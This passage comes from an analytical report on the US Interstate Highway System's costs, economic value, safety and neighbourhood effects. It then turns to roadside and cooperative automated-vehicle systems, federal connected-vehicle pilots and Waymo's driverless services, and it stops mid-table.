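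The delay was less serious than it appears from the dates, because drivers had most of the network within about 25 years. The states built 54% of the miles in the 1960s and another 31% in the 1970s. By October 2002 only 5.6 miles remained, according to *Interstate System*, an archived page of official figures.

### Why a mile came to cost three times as much

Brooks and Liscow found that a new Interstate mile cost $8.5 million in 1958–63 and about $16 million more by the mid-1980s, in constant dollars. They digitised yearly records of federal Interstate spending in each state and combined them with a map of each mile's opening date. They counted only new construction, including land and engineering, and left out Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia. Because states spend money before a road opens, Brooks and Liscow matched each mile with spending from its opening year and the two years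 before. They averaged the results over six-year periods.

The increase barely changed when Brooks and Liscow adjusted for slope, water, population density and fixed differences between states, so it was probably not caused by states building the easy miles first and leaving the mountains and city centres until last. Historical accounts also suggest that states often started with the busiest corridors, which were not the easy ones.

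Higher prices for labour and materials explain little of the rise in cost per mile. Construction wages and materials prices rose only slightly faster than general inflation. According to the Federal Highway Administration, land made up only 13.1% of the final cost. States must therefore have been using more labour and materials per mile. After 1970, the share of miles with an elevated section rose by 28%, and routes became less direct. Noise walls, which hardly existed before the early 1970s, became steadily more common.

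To explain the rise in costs, Brooks and Liscow estimated how cost varied with factors such as family income before 1970, then calculated how much extra cost the later changes in those factors would predict. Rising incomes and house values together accounted for 53% of the increase that geography did not explain. Richer people may want better roads or be better at getting officials to listen to them. The 53% figure is somewhat uncertain, though, because it relies on the relationship before 1970, and when Brooks and Liscow measured that relationship another way, they found no statistically significant link between income and cost until after 1970.

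Brooks and Liscow propose that "citizen voice" raised costs. From the late 1960s, new laws required agencies to consider residents' concerns, a 1971 Supreme Court ruling made agencies easier to sue, and environmental and homeowner groups grew stronger. The growth of land-use lawsuits accounts for 38% of the cost increase on its own, and for 65% together with incomes and house values, though in the paper's introduction they put the lawsuits' share at about a quarter. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, because lawsuits rose alongside many other social changes and a count of court cases that mention "land use" is a crude measure of residents' power.

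Their example is Interstate 696 in the suburbs of Detroit. The state built one leg in the 1960s with little resistance. A later leg, opened in the 1980s, cost three times as much. Its planned route would have split a largely Jewish community, and residents fought it for decades. In the final compromise, the state hired a rabbi as a consultant, sank the whole leg below ground level, built three 700-foot plazas over it, and added noise walls and footpaths.

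The extra spending was justified if the plazas and walls were worth more to residents than they cost. In that case, the later road was better, and the earlier one had looked cheap because its price left out the harm to its neighbours. But if well-connected groups were securing features of little value, the extra money was wasted. Brooks and Liscow could not determine which was the case.

Costs kept rising after the main construction years. In *Does the US have an infrastructure cost problem?*, Mehrotra, Turner and Uribe found that the price of new Interstate lane miles more than doubled between 1984 and 2008, yet spending per mile driven fell by 10%. A programme can therefore look much worse when its spending is compared with what it builds than with how much people use it.

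### What the roads were worth

Economists usually value the Interstates by removing them from a model of the economy and estimating how much poorer the country becomes. Treb Allen and Costas Arkolakis did this in a widely cited 2014 study, in which they modelled trade between American regions, estimated how transport costs affect it, and let workers move in response. In *Replication of Allen & Arkolakis 2014* (2021) they corrected errors in their data, including some double-counted truck shipments. They now estimate that removing the Interstates would reduce national welfare by 1.1 to 1.6%, or $150 billion to $230 billion a year in 2007 dollars.

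Jaworski, Kitchens and Nigai (2020), in *Highways and Globalization*, built a more detailed model with over 3,000 counties, 22 industries and 36 foreign trading partners. When they removed the Interstates from the model, firms had to send goods over slower highways or by rail, water or air, and the extra traffic slowed other trucks. National output fell by between $421 billion and $578 billion in 2012 dollars, or 2.6 to 3.6%. Worse access to foreign markets caused about a quarter to a third of the loss.

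Most of the gap between the two studies comes from supply chains. A factory that pays more to ship its parts passes the cost on to the next factory, which also pays more for shipping. When Jaworski and colleagues removed these links between industries, their estimate fell to $224.5 billion.

Their figures for the system's yearly cost add up to about $52 billion, covering a 5% return on the original construction cost, plus maintenance and improvements. Allen and Arkolakis's lowest estimate is nearly three times as large, and Jaworski and colleagues' estimates are eight to eleven times as large.

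Both models estimate the value of the roads by removing the Interstates and leaving the rest of today's road network as it is. Without the 1956 act, however, states would probably have built more toll roads in the busiest corridors, as some were already doing, and widened other highways, so the federal programme itself contributed less than these estimates. On the other hand, the models concentrate on moving goods and leave out gains such as faster commuting.

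Fernald (1997), in *Roads to Prosperity?*, looked at what happened while the network was going up. American productivity grew quickly during the road-building boom and slowed after 1973, when the boom was over. Roads might have caused the growth, but a richer country might also have chosen to build more roads, or the two trends might have coincided by chance. Fernald separated these possibilities by comparing 29 sectors of the economy from 1953 to 1989. If roads raise productivity, they should do most for businesses that use a lot of vehicles. In simplified form, he tested whether:

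*sector's productivity growth − average productivity growth = φ × (sector's vehicle share − average vehicle share) × growth of the road stock + other influences*

A sector's vehicle share is the cost of its vehicles as a fraction of the value it adds, and averages about 1.6%. If φ is positive, sectors with a high vehicle share pull ahead of others when road building speeds up and lose that advantage when it slows. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the country had simply built more roads because it was richer.

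Fernald's estimates imply that roads added about one percentage point a year more to productivity growth before 1973 than afterwards, which would explain most of the 1.3-point slowdown in productivity growth. For the period after 1973, he could not rule out that an additional road earned only a normal return, or even none. He concluded that the road-building boom raised the level of productivity once but did not permanently increase its growth rate.

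The first motorway between two cities replaces a slow trip on ordinary roads. A second one beside it saves only the time drivers lose to traffic on the first, plus any benefit to places the first missed. The high average return on the original system is therefore a poor guide to the return on the next road. Some later roads still had high returns. Fernald cites a Congressional Budget Office survey that put the average real return on new urban highways at 10 to 20%. Allen and Arkolakis (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Transportation Infrastructure Improvements*, found that returns vary greatly from one link to another.

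Fernald's result rules out using the return on the 1950s and 1960s construction to forecast the return on roadside sensors and radios. But these would not simply duplicate the Interstates, so the result does not show that they would be a poor investment.

### Safety

Controlled access makes a road safer because a central reservation keeps opposing traffic apart, bridges replace crossroads, and drivers can join or leave only by ramps.

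The Interstates now carry about a quarter of the miles that Americans drive. In 1955 the Clay Committee reported that each mile driven on this type of road was a quarter to a half as deadly as a mile on an older road. If that ratio still holds, national road deaths are 13 to 19% lower than they would be with the same driving and no Interstates. This is only an illustration, because other roads have also become safer since 1955, and new motorways encourage people to drive more, which offsets some of the gain. Drivers did not have to buy anything to benefit, and the benefit began on the day a stretch opened.

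### Homes, neighbourhoods and revolts

Construction displaced one million people in the two decades after the 1956 act, according to Wikipedia's *Interstate Highway System*. At three or four people per household, that would be roughly 250,000 to 330,000 homes. One million is a round number, so it indicates only the scale of the loss.

Many more people kept their homes but ended up living beside a freeway, as Americans call an urban motorway. Brinkman and Lin (2022) studied the effect on them in *Freeway Revolts! The Quality of Life Effects of Highways*. A new freeway makes distant jobs easier to reach, but it also brings noise and pollution and creates a barrier. People near the centre of a city already live close to many jobs, so they gain less access but suffer the same nuisance. In data for 64 metropolitan areas from 1950 to 2010, central neighbourhoods next to freeways grew more slowly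 than equally central ones farther away. In the suburbs, where a freeway improved access more, this difference was smaller or absent.

They then built a model of Chicago in which people choose where to live and work. Being next to a freeway made a neighbourhood 18% less attractive, apart from any change in access to jobs, and the effect had almost vanished 2.4 miles away. The total harm across the metropolitan area was equivalent to about 5% of income. Roughly half of that harm came from freeways acting as barriers to local travel. Old travel diaries showed that people made fewer short trips across the line of a new freeway, and that those trips took longer.

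That 5% is larger, as a percentage, than the national gains from trade in either of the models above. But subtracting one from the other would be wrong, because the Chicago figure leaves out the benefit of faster commuting and applies to one large city whose freeways pass through many people's neighbourhoods. It does suggest that a cost-benefit comparison that counts only construction and maintenance as costs leaves out a large one.

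Nathaniel Baum-Snow estimated in 2007 that freeways also reduced central-city populations by 25%. Brinkman and Lin attribute about a third of that to the damage to neighbourhoods, and the rest would mostly reflect easier commuting from farther out. Not everyone would count all of this as harm, since families who moved to the suburbs often got more space, but the people who stayed lost neighbours.

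Early planners met little opposition, but protests eventually spread to at least 50 cities. A federal survey between October 1967 and June 1968 recorded 123 "freeway revolts". Some stopped a route, and others moved it. Brinkman and Lin measured the effect by comparing the freeways states built with the 1955 maps the Bureau had sent to Congress. They calculated how closely each neighbourhood's distance from a planned freeway matched its distance from a real one, with 1 as a perfect match. Within ten miles of city centres, the figure fell from 0.85 for freeways that opened in 1955–57 to 0.68 by 1993. Suburban routes stayed much closer to the plan.

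The freeway revolts protected some people more than others. Later freeways increasingly went through neighbourhoods that had been less dense, more Black and less educated. Land there may have been cheaper, and residents may have found it harder to use the new laws.

### What the funding encouraged

Federal funding gave officials a good reason to choose freeways over rail, even if they had never considered the merits of either. Suppose a city in 1960 could ease the same traffic with a $100 million freeway or a $40 million rail line. If the freeway was on the Interstate map, the state would pay $10 million and the federal government would pay the rest. The state and city would have to find all $40 million for the rail line, because the Highway Trust Fund paid only for highways. They would therefore spend less by choosing the freeway, although it would cost the country more.

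The 90% federal share also gave states less reason to control costs. Brooks and Liscow note that there was broadly no cap on what a state could spend on an approved route. A state could build an expensive road slowly and rely on Congress to keep authorising money.

Even so, the funding rules were not solely to blame. Planners had chosen most of the routes in the 1940s and early 1950s, when the federal share was 50%, and the early design standards already called for freeways that met near city centres. The share was also 90% both before and after 1970, so it alone cannot explain why costs rose sharply around then. Cheap federal money probably let states build the existing plans before most residents could object, and later helped pay for the walls and tunnels that residents demanded. A larger state share would have slowed both the early construction and the later additions.

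The rules for upkeep had a clearer effect. For the first 20 years, federal highway money could go only to new construction and full reconstruction, according to the National Academies. In 1976, Congress allowed states to spend it on resurfacing and major repairs too. By then, trucks were heavier and more numerous than the designers had expected, and many states found it cheaper to resurface roads than to rebuild their foundations. Resurfacing kept the roads smooth but often raised their lifetime cost, because each new surface tends to wear out sooner than the last.

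In *What can history tell us about today's infrastructure crisis?*, Mcnally (2017) interviews Peter Norton, a transport historian at the University of Virginia. Norton admires Eisenhower's attention to long-term goals and his wish to make roads pay for themselves, but calls the fuel tax "powerful, but defective". He thinks it changed the question from how best to connect people, goods and destinations to how to move the most cars, and that it charged drivers too crudely. He compares it to a shop that sells everything at the same price per pound, whatever the goods cost to make. A driver on an expensive urban freeway at rush hour paid about the same tax per gallon as one on an empty country road.

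Norton thinks the country built "lavish infrastructure we could not afford to maintain", and would now abandon some of it and charge for the rest by electronic tolls. His criticism of the tax is persuasive, but because the tax was crude, money raised from drivers on busy roads could also fund quiet ones, which allowed the network to be completed. Tolls could do the same if the government pooled the money, but drivers would then no longer pay only for the roads they used. Norton told Mcnally that "we don't need smart roads if cars are smart enough", and he worries that automated vehicles would increase driving and sprawl.

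### Why it worked in 1956

The best evidence that the programme's design worked is that construction sped up after 1956. The states had built little of the planned network before the money arrived, then built more than half of it in a decade. Long-term funding and the high federal share almost certainly caused the increase in speed.

They do not explain why the roads were so useful once open. The roads' usefulness depended on circumstances that Congress did not create in 1956, and a programme on the Interstate model would need either the same circumstances or substitutes for them.

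1. **The users already existed.** Tens of millions of cars were already burning taxed fuel, so the money did not depend on how fast people adopted something new. A programme without existing users needs another source of money until they arrive, and some reason to expect them.

2. **The product had passed its test.** Drivers had paid tolls to use the turnpikes when free roads were available, which is better evidence of value than any forecast. Engineers had also learned how to build such roads. A newer technology would need trials that show a comparable benefit, preferably before a national commitment.

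3. **Any car could use the road.** A ten-year-old Ford needed no new part to drive up the ramp. Carmakers did not have to agree on anything, and nobody had to wait for old cars to wear out. If a system works only with special equipment, the programme must get that equipment into vehicles as well as build the roadside part.

4. **Each piece was useful by itself.** States built most Interstates in separate stretches and joined them up later. Ten miles of motorway around a congested town saved time at once, even if both ends led back to the old road. Gaps and delays therefore reduced the benefits without wiping them out. A system that is useful only when nearly complete would carry a much greater risk from the kind of delay that the Interstates suffered.

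5. **The roads aged slowly and could serve new vehicles.** Most of the original foundations are still in use, under cars and trucks that their designers never saw. Planners could get the traffic forecast badly wrong and still leave something valuable behind. With equipment that lasts only a few years, the government would have to plan for replacement from the beginning, and a mistake in the first design could cost it most of the investment.

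## What roadside and cooperative systems do for a vehicle

Any car could use an Interstate, but a vehicle's benefit from roadside electronics depends on how much of the driving they handle. A radio might only send the vehicle the timing of a traffic light, or a roadside computer might choose the vehicle's path. A failed message can do more harm when the vehicle relies more heavily on this equipment.

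### Signal timing and hazard warnings

The simplest service broadcasts a traffic light's colour and the time until it changes. A vehicle can use this to arrive on green:

*target speed = distance to the junction ÷ time until the light turns green*

A vehicle 60 metres from a light that will turn green in 30 seconds can avoid stopping by averaging two metres a second.

*A Roadside Unit for Infrastructure Assisted Intersection Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, Machado and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of two small automated electric cars in a university car park. Around the junction, the cars accelerated and braked 73 to 75% less than a human driver on the same course. They travelled at about 5 mph without other traffic, and the paper describes the equipment as a teaching tool. If a car lost the radio link, it kept its target speed. On a public road, that would be safe only if the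 car could also see the traffic light with its own cameras.

Hazard warnings take a longer route, through a traffic control centre. *A connected and automated vehicle readiness framework to support road authorities* (Madadi, Silvano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lane closed by a crash. A roadside unit with sensors detects the crash and reports it to the centre, which identifies the units upstream and sends them the warning to broadcast to approaching vehicles. A vehicle one kilometre away at 110 km/h takes about 33 seconds to reach the crash, so a delay of a second or two does little harm.

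Messages can reach vehicles without a roadside radio for the last step. In a Nordic trial that Madadi and colleagues describe, a warning about road works went from a maintenance truck to a roadside unit, then through carmakers' computers to the vehicles. They note that many of these services have not run long enough for accurate estimates of their effects.

### A pedestrian behind a bus

*Towards Fully Intelligent Transportation through Infrastructure-Vehicle Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages of increasingly close cooperation between roads and vehicles. In the first, roadside systems send what their sensors detect to vehicles that can already drive themselves. In the second, they take over most of the perception, and in the third they also plan each vehicle's path. Two of the four authors worked for PerceptIn, which was developing such systems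 commercially, so their claims about benefits need outside confirmation. Their account of technical problems is more credible because they had no commercial reason to exaggerate them.

In an example of the first stage, an automated car is driving at 50 km/h towards a bus at a stop, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind the bus. The bus hides the pedestrian from the car's sensors, but a roadside sensing station across the street has a clear view. The station has three cameras, three radars, two lidars, a computer and a roadside unit.

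1. The station detects the pedestrian. Its computer takes about 50 milliseconds to process each camera or lidar frame, which allows 20 updates a second.
2. The computer locates the pedestrian on a map. It knows the station's own position and the angle of each sensor, so it can convert a distance and direction into map coordinates. By comparing successive frames, it also estimates the pedestrian's speed and heading.
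3. It encodes the result as a short record with the time, type of object, shape, location, speed and heading. A station takes in at least 100 megabytes of raw data a second and produces about 100 kilobytes of these records, a thousandth as much.
4. The roadside unit transmits the record directly to the car. In Liu and colleagues' deployment, the radio reached about 300 metres and the average delay was under 25 milliseconds.
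5. The car fuses the record with its own view. At least ten times a second, its software merges the detections from its own sensors and nearby stations, then passes the result to the programs that predict movement and plan the car's path. The car can now slow down before its own sensors could have detected anyone.

The last step works only if the car knows its own position accurately. A car that places itself two metres too far to the left will misjudge where the pedestrian is relative to it, and may calculate that someone in its lane is on the pavement.

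Processing and transmission take about 75 milliseconds, and the record may wait up to another 100 milliseconds for the car's next update. In 175 milliseconds, the car travels 2.4 metres and a walking pedestrian moves about 25 centimetres. This is a small loss if the station detected the pedestrian when the car was still three seconds, or 42 metres, from the bus. A steady delay is also easy to correct, because the record includes a timestamp and the car can estimate how far the pedestrian has moved since then.

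### Late, missing and forged messages

Irregular delay, which engineers call jitter, is harder to handle. The car's software must decide whether to wait for each update from the station or carry on without it. If an update misses its deadline, the car relies on its own sensors until the next one arrives. Liu and colleagues measured jitter of 3 to 100 milliseconds and concluded that cooperative driving requires jitter below 5 milliseconds.

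*The Necessity of Adaptive Data Fusion in Infrastructure-Augmented Autonomous Driving System* (2022) reports another field test, in which the delay was usually 15 to 35 milliseconds but sometimes reached 100. A vehicle that used a simple fusion method missed about 30% of the roadside data. Liu and Gaudiot (2021), in *Rise of the Autonomous Machines*, also give 100 milliseconds as the upper end of the delay on commercial 4G and 5G networks.

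The danger from missed updates depends on whether they come in clusters. The car in the example travels 1.4 metres during one missed update. If each update had an independent 30% chance of missing its deadline, any three in a row would all miss only 2.7% of the time. But *INTERNEURON* (2022) found that jitter stayed high for a considerable part of a vehicle's trip, so misses probably do cluster. In a two-second gap, the car would travel 28 metres, about twice the braking distance from 50 km/h on a dry road.

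A car can safely fall back on its own sensors only if it was already driving cautiously enough to rely on them alone. It should not pass the bus at full speed just because no station has reported a pedestrian, since the report may have been lost.

The car's detections may also conflict with the station's. In Liu and colleagues' system, the car's own sensors always take priority, which protects the car from a faulty station. In the case of the bus, however, the car detects nobody behind the bus and the station detects somebody. If the software treats this as a conflict, it will discard the information the car needs from the station. The software has to distinguish areas the car's sensors show to be empty from areas they cannot observe.

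The same distinction limits what a forged message can do. If an attacker reports an empty lane, a car that gives priority to its own sensors will still stop for a pedestrian it can see. But it cannot check a report of a pedestrian behind a bus, so an attacker could make it brake unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues call security the most critical challenge and warn that false data could be lethal. The usual defence is a digital signature backed by a certificate, which shows that a message came from an approved device and has not been altered. The signature does not show that the message is true, so an attacker who takes control of a station can still send false reports with a valid signature.

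The certificates can cause failures. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Balke, Simek and Rafferty, 2022) reports that developers in three federal connected-vehicle pilots did much of their testing with the certificate system switched off. When the sites switched the system on, some applications stopped working as intended, and certificate problems made some roadside units malfunction.

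### Moving perception and planning to the road

In the second of Liu and colleagues' stages, the vehicle keeps only enough sensing to react to immediate obstacles and relies on roadside equipment to detect what is farther ahead. Sensing, perception and working out the vehicle's position accounted for more than 80% of the computing power and hardware cost of their vehicles. They estimated that moving this work to the roadside would eventually cut the cost of an automated vehicle by more than half.

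But the vehicle can no longer drive normally if the messages stop. Liu and colleagues therefore propose using data from other stations if one fails, and the ordinary 5G network if the direct radio fails. If both networks fail, the vehicle has to do something safe, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. A vehicle built this way would also be of little use on a road without stations, so short stretches of this network, unlike short stretches of Interstate, would not be useful.

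In the third stage, the infrastructure also handles planning. A central computer combines reports from every station and vehicle and plans each vehicle's route to spread traffic across the network. The stations then plan the vehicle's exact path over each stretch of road. Each vehicle still needs its own planner for when the stations are unavailable.

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, built a 1:15 scale model of this stage at a four-way junction without traffic lights. A lidar detects all the cars, and the connected ones also report their positions by radio. If the lidar detects a car at a position no connected car has reported, a computer treats it as possibly human-driven. The computer gives human-driven cars the highest priority because it cannot command them, and ranks the connected cars in the order they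 arrive. For each connected car, it starts with the maximum speed and lowers it step by step until the car's predicted path no longer conflicts with that of a higher-priority car.

The model shows how a road could coordinate the two kinds of traffic, but it largely avoids position error, one of the main practical difficulties. The connected cars got their positions from a motion-capture system like those in film studios, so they had hardly any of the error that real vehicles have. The computer matched a detected car to a reported one if they were within 13.5 centimetres of each other, which is two metres at full scale. On a real street, a larger error could make a connected car look like a human-driven one. *Comprehensive review on smart highway evolution and research 2025* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still lists managing mixed traffic among the challenges.

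A roadside computer may also have too narrow a view to guide a vehicle well. *DH-VLM* (2026), which describes a system in which the road helps a vehicle plan, reports that the roadside computer often gave incomplete or inaccurate guidance, which could mislead the vehicle's own planner, unless it combined its own images with those from vehicles. So even when the road does the planning, it may need vehicles with good cameras, which would reduce the savings from removing their equipment.

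### Stations, power and unit costs

Each of Liu and colleagues' stations covers 125 metres in each direction, so full coverage takes at least four per kilometre. A station can draw up to 800 watts. For the 78,680 kilometres of Interstate:

*78,680 km × 4 stations per km ≈ 315,000 stations*

*315,000 stations × 800 W ≈ 252 megawatts at peak*

If every station ran at its peak all year, the network would use about 2.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. The load per kilometre is only 3.2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, but every station needs a reliable supply, even on remote stretches.

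The calculation assumes four stations per kilometre, each covering 250 metres with no overlap, so if one fails, vehicles lose coverage for 250 metres. That may be acceptable when vehicles can drive without help, but the second stage depends on neighbouring stations filling the gap. Keeping every point in view of two stations would double the number of stations to about 630,000.

Newer designs need less power. The 2021 station used several Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics processors, a model from 2017. In *Economic Analysis of Smart Roadside Infrastructure Sensors for Connected and Automated Mobility*, Kloeker, Joeken and Eckstein (2023) assumed a peak of 400 watts per station, which would halve the Interstate total to 126 megawatts. They expected a purpose-built computer to use much less, though nobody sold one yet. Liu and colleagues were also looking at low-power chips, and at fibre-optic links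 that would let several stations share one computer.

The price of roadside equipment varies greatly with what it has to do. Evans and colleagues estimate that a roadside unit alone costs $7,000 to $15,000 to deploy. Bae and colleagues used a $7,152 full-size lidar and a $2,988 computer for their scale model. Two such lidars and the computer would cost about $17,300, not including cameras, radars, a radio, a pole, a power supply and installation.

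Kloeker and colleagues used quotations from suppliers to a large German test site to estimate the cost of building and running a sensing station at every junction in several German cities over 15 years. In Cologne, 8,610 stations with cameras and lidar would cost about €1.36 billion, after discounting future costs at 1.75% a year. Construction would account for 23% of this and operation for the rest. Maintenance and upgrades made up 88% of the operating cost, because the model replaces equipment on a four-year cycle. Staff, central computing and electricity made up the other 12%. Electricity would therefore be a small part of the cost of a network on the Interstates, even though the total power demand looks large.

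These totals work out to about €37,000 to build each station and €8,100 a year to run it. Motorway stations cost more than average, at roughly €200,000 each over the 15 years, because Kloeker and colleagues assumed the sites would have no existing masts or power supply. They regard the city total as an upper limit because a city is unlikely to equip every junction.

Cheaper sensors would reduce the cost but be less useful. Stations with only cameras would cost €580 million in Cologne, but in the model cameras are fully useful for less than half the day because they work poorly in the dark. Cameras with radar, at €720 million, gave the best value. Kloeker and colleagues based much of this ranking on their own judgements of how the sensors compare, not on field measurements.

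### What the federal pilots measured

Three pilots in New York, Tampa and Wyoming provide the best American field evidence on connected vehicles. The federal government gave them a combined $45 million starting in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024). All three tested warnings for human drivers, so they measured whether people responded to an alert, not whether an automated vehicle drove better.

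New York had the strongest design. *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* (Talas, Opie and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 3,000 vehicles that the city fitted with warning devices. The city also installed more than 450 roadside units. Some devices stayed silent throughout, recording when they would have warned the driver. The others were silent until 20 May 2021 and then began to give warnings. This let evaluators compare how people drove with and without a warning in similar situations.

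The Volpe Center, the transportation department's research centre, analysed about 160,000 alerts, and Balke and colleagues summarise the results. When drivers got a red-light warning, the rate of violations was 41% lower than when the alert was silent, and drivers braked 0.4 seconds sooner. Speed warnings increased compliance with the limit by 16%, and lane-change warnings reduced unsafe lane changes by 46%. Forward-collision warnings, which alert a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead, reduced near-crashes by 25% in one common situation, but this result fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

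Some devices switched from silent alerts to real warnings too early or too late. After Volpe excluded the affected alerts, it had too few silent ones for most applications, so for everything except the speed warning it pooled all the silent alerts and compared them with all the real ones, regardless of vehicle or month. Differences between drivers or seasons could have affected the results. Still, a 41% difference is large, and it is obvious how a red-light warning would work.

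The city also ran simulations, which gave much more favourable results than measurements on the streets. Both used time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The table shows the change in the 15th percentile, which is towards the dangerous end of the range. A positive number means more time to react.

| Warning | Field observations | Change in the field, seconds | Change in simulation, seconds |
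|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 632 | +0.20, not significant | +1.60 |
| Blind spot | 15 | −0.10, not significant | +2.43 |
| Lane change | 15 | +0.27, not significant | +2.03 |
| Crossing traffic at a junction | 29 | +2.95, significant | +2.95 |

The simulated results warrant some caution too. The evaluators mark the forward-collision gain as significant, but its confidence interval (−0.23 to +3.43 seconds) includes zero. The two results for crossing traffic are identical to three decimal places, as are their intervals, so one is probably a copying error.

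The field samples were small because V2V warnings need two equipped vehicles to meet. If 1% of vehicles have the radio, only about one encounter in 10,000 will be between two equipped vehicles. A V2I red-light warning needs just one equipped vehicle and one equipped junction. This helps explain why V2I produced two-thirds of New York's alerts, and it makes V2I a better place to start when few cars have radios.

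Crashes in New York that damaged only property also fell after adjustment for traffic, with rear-end collisions down 9.4% and sideswipes down 15%. But these figures covered thousands of crashes across the city, and very few could have involved the equipped vehicles. The city's own team attributed the fall to all the safety measures under way at the time.

Tampa equipped about 1,000 private cars and 49 junctions, but most of the warnings drivers received were false. Of 150 forward-collision alerts, nine were correct and 132 were false, mostly because the device could not tell which lane the other vehicle was in. The city also tried roadside lidar to warn drivers about pedestrians at a busy crossing outside a courthouse, but 85% of its 27 warnings were false. Tampa replaced the lidar with a thermal sensor, but the pandemic then changed travel patterns and the new system recorded no warnings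 from the participants' cars.

The department's summary credits a warning on Tampa's motorway exit with reducing the travel-time index, which is rush-hour travel time divided by travel time at quieter hours, by 30%. But rush-hour travel time fell by only 2.1%. If both figures describe the same trips, travel at quieter hours must have become about 39% slower, so most of the drop in the index would not be a benefit. The follow-up period was only 34 days.

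Wyoming tested the technology on 402 miles of I-80. It installed 76 roadside units, or about one every five miles, and equipped 327 vehicles, mostly heavy trucks, snowploughs and police cars. At four per kilometre, the same stretch would have needed nearly 2,600 sensing stations.

Chupp, Lam and Najm (2022), in *Limited Analysis of the Wyoming Department of Transportation Connected Vehicle Pilot*, found that vehicles slowed by at least 5 mph within ten seconds of 85% of the valid forward-collision alerts. But the vehicles were closing on the one ahead at an average of 27 mph, so many drivers would have braked anyway, and Wyoming had no silent alerts for comparison. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) reported that 60% of drivers slowed or stopped after a high-wind alert and 50% slowed after a winter storm alert, but these drivers may also have been responding to the weather itself.

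In Wyoming, the road agency benefited most clearly. Reports on road conditions rose from 4.3 to 16.9 per section per day, which gave the traffic centre better information for warning all drivers, including those without the equipment.

Staff at all three sites told Balke and colleagues that suppliers and standards had made the technology seem more mature than it was. Satellite positioning worked poorly among New York's tall buildings, and trailers blocked the radio signals from Wyoming's trucks. In Tampa, one amateur radio operator cut data uploads by up to half. Engineers worked around many of these problems, and in 2018 devices from the three sites exchanged messages on a closed track. A national programme would need time for similar work. It could not simply reuse the pilots' equipment, because regulators have since phased out its radio standard.

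### Evidence from automated vehicles

The 41% fall in red-light violations does not carry over to automated vehicles, because they don't get distracted and a competent one already stops at a red light it can detect. They would gain mainly from information about things their sensors cannot detect. The false alarms in the pilots could do more harm in automated vehicles than in human-driven ones. A person can look up and ignore a mistaken warning, but an automated vehicle that acted on it might brake hard in moving traffic.

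Liu and colleagues make the most striking claim from the field, that roadside sensing reduced disengagements (occasions when a human takes over from the software) by more than 90% at their site. They do not report how many disengagements there were, how far the vehicles drove or whether anything else changed. The claim could reflect either a fall from ten to fewer than one disengagement per thousand kilometres or a much less useful improvement on one difficult street.

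Recent research is more informative about when shared perception helps. *Scalable Edge-assisted Fusion and Path Prediction for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acted on the information it received, so an error could lead to a crash. A run succeeded only if the vehicle avoided a collision, did not brake for an object that wasn't there, and maintained at least 60% of its target speed. The last two conditions matter because a vehicle could avoid every collision by staying still.

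The researchers compared ways of combining data from several sources. In late fusion, each source lists the objects it has detected, and a computer merges the lists. This was fast but missed hidden dangers, because merging the lists cannot recover an object that no source recognised. In feature-level fusion, the sources share partly processed sensor data, so two weak views of a pedestrian can combine into one clear detection. This found the hidden dangers, but its information went out of date when the system was busy. A third version, which adjusted its workload as it ran, also found the hidden dangers and still delivered the data on time.

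Detecting hidden pedestrians remains a good reason to use roadside sensing, but a station that works well on a quiet street may fail to keep up at a crowded junction, where vehicles need it most. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) also describes collisions traced to late messages and errors in a vehicle's estimated position.

According to *CoInfra* (2025), a project that built a roadside sensing system for bad weather, researchers have mostly tested cooperative perception in simulation or with idealised timing, while real networks deliver some messages late and lose others. A trial modelled on New York's silent alerts could provide better evidence. Automated vehicles could drive past the same stations many times, with the software recording every roadside message but using only a random half of them. Comparing collisions, near-misses and needless braking with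 and without the messages would show how much the stations helped.

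## Whether automated vehicles need help from the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries passengers with no human driver in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas, and it did not wait for anyone to equip the roads. This refutes the strongest argument for roadside systems, that vehicles cannot drive themselves without them, but it does not refute several weaker arguments.

### Four claims about roadside systems

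An advocate might claim that roadside systems are necessary for driverless operation, that they make it safer, that they make it cheaper, or that they improve overall traffic flow. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

If one automated vehicle service works without help from the road, that help is not necessary, at least on the roads and in the weather where the service operates. Testing whether roadside messages make automated vehicles safer requires comparing a vehicle that uses them with the same vehicle without them. Companies usually publish comparisons with human drivers, which do not measure the effect of the messages.

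The cost claim depends on how many vehicles share the equipment. Kloeker and colleagues estimated that a motorway station would cost €200,000 over 15 years. At that rate, the 315,000 stations needed to cover the Interstates would cost €63 billion. If relying on the stations made each vehicle €50,000 cheaper, operators would have to buy 1.26 million such vehicles over the 15 years for the savings to equal the cost. The vehicles would still need their own sensors whenever they left the Interstates.

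Traffic flow can get worse even while safety improves. According to state data compiled for Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Waymo's vehicles now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Those miles could add to congestion even if none of them involved a crash. Better roadside coordination might ease that congestion, but so might a charge on empty miles.

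### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimates, relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 of the cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with a few dozen in each of the newest markets. Sources differ on whether Waymo serves 13 or 15 places. In September, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day.

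Waymo publishes its driverless mileage and crash rates for five metropolitan areas. An earlier company paper, accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, breaks the results down by crash type. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) summarises a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
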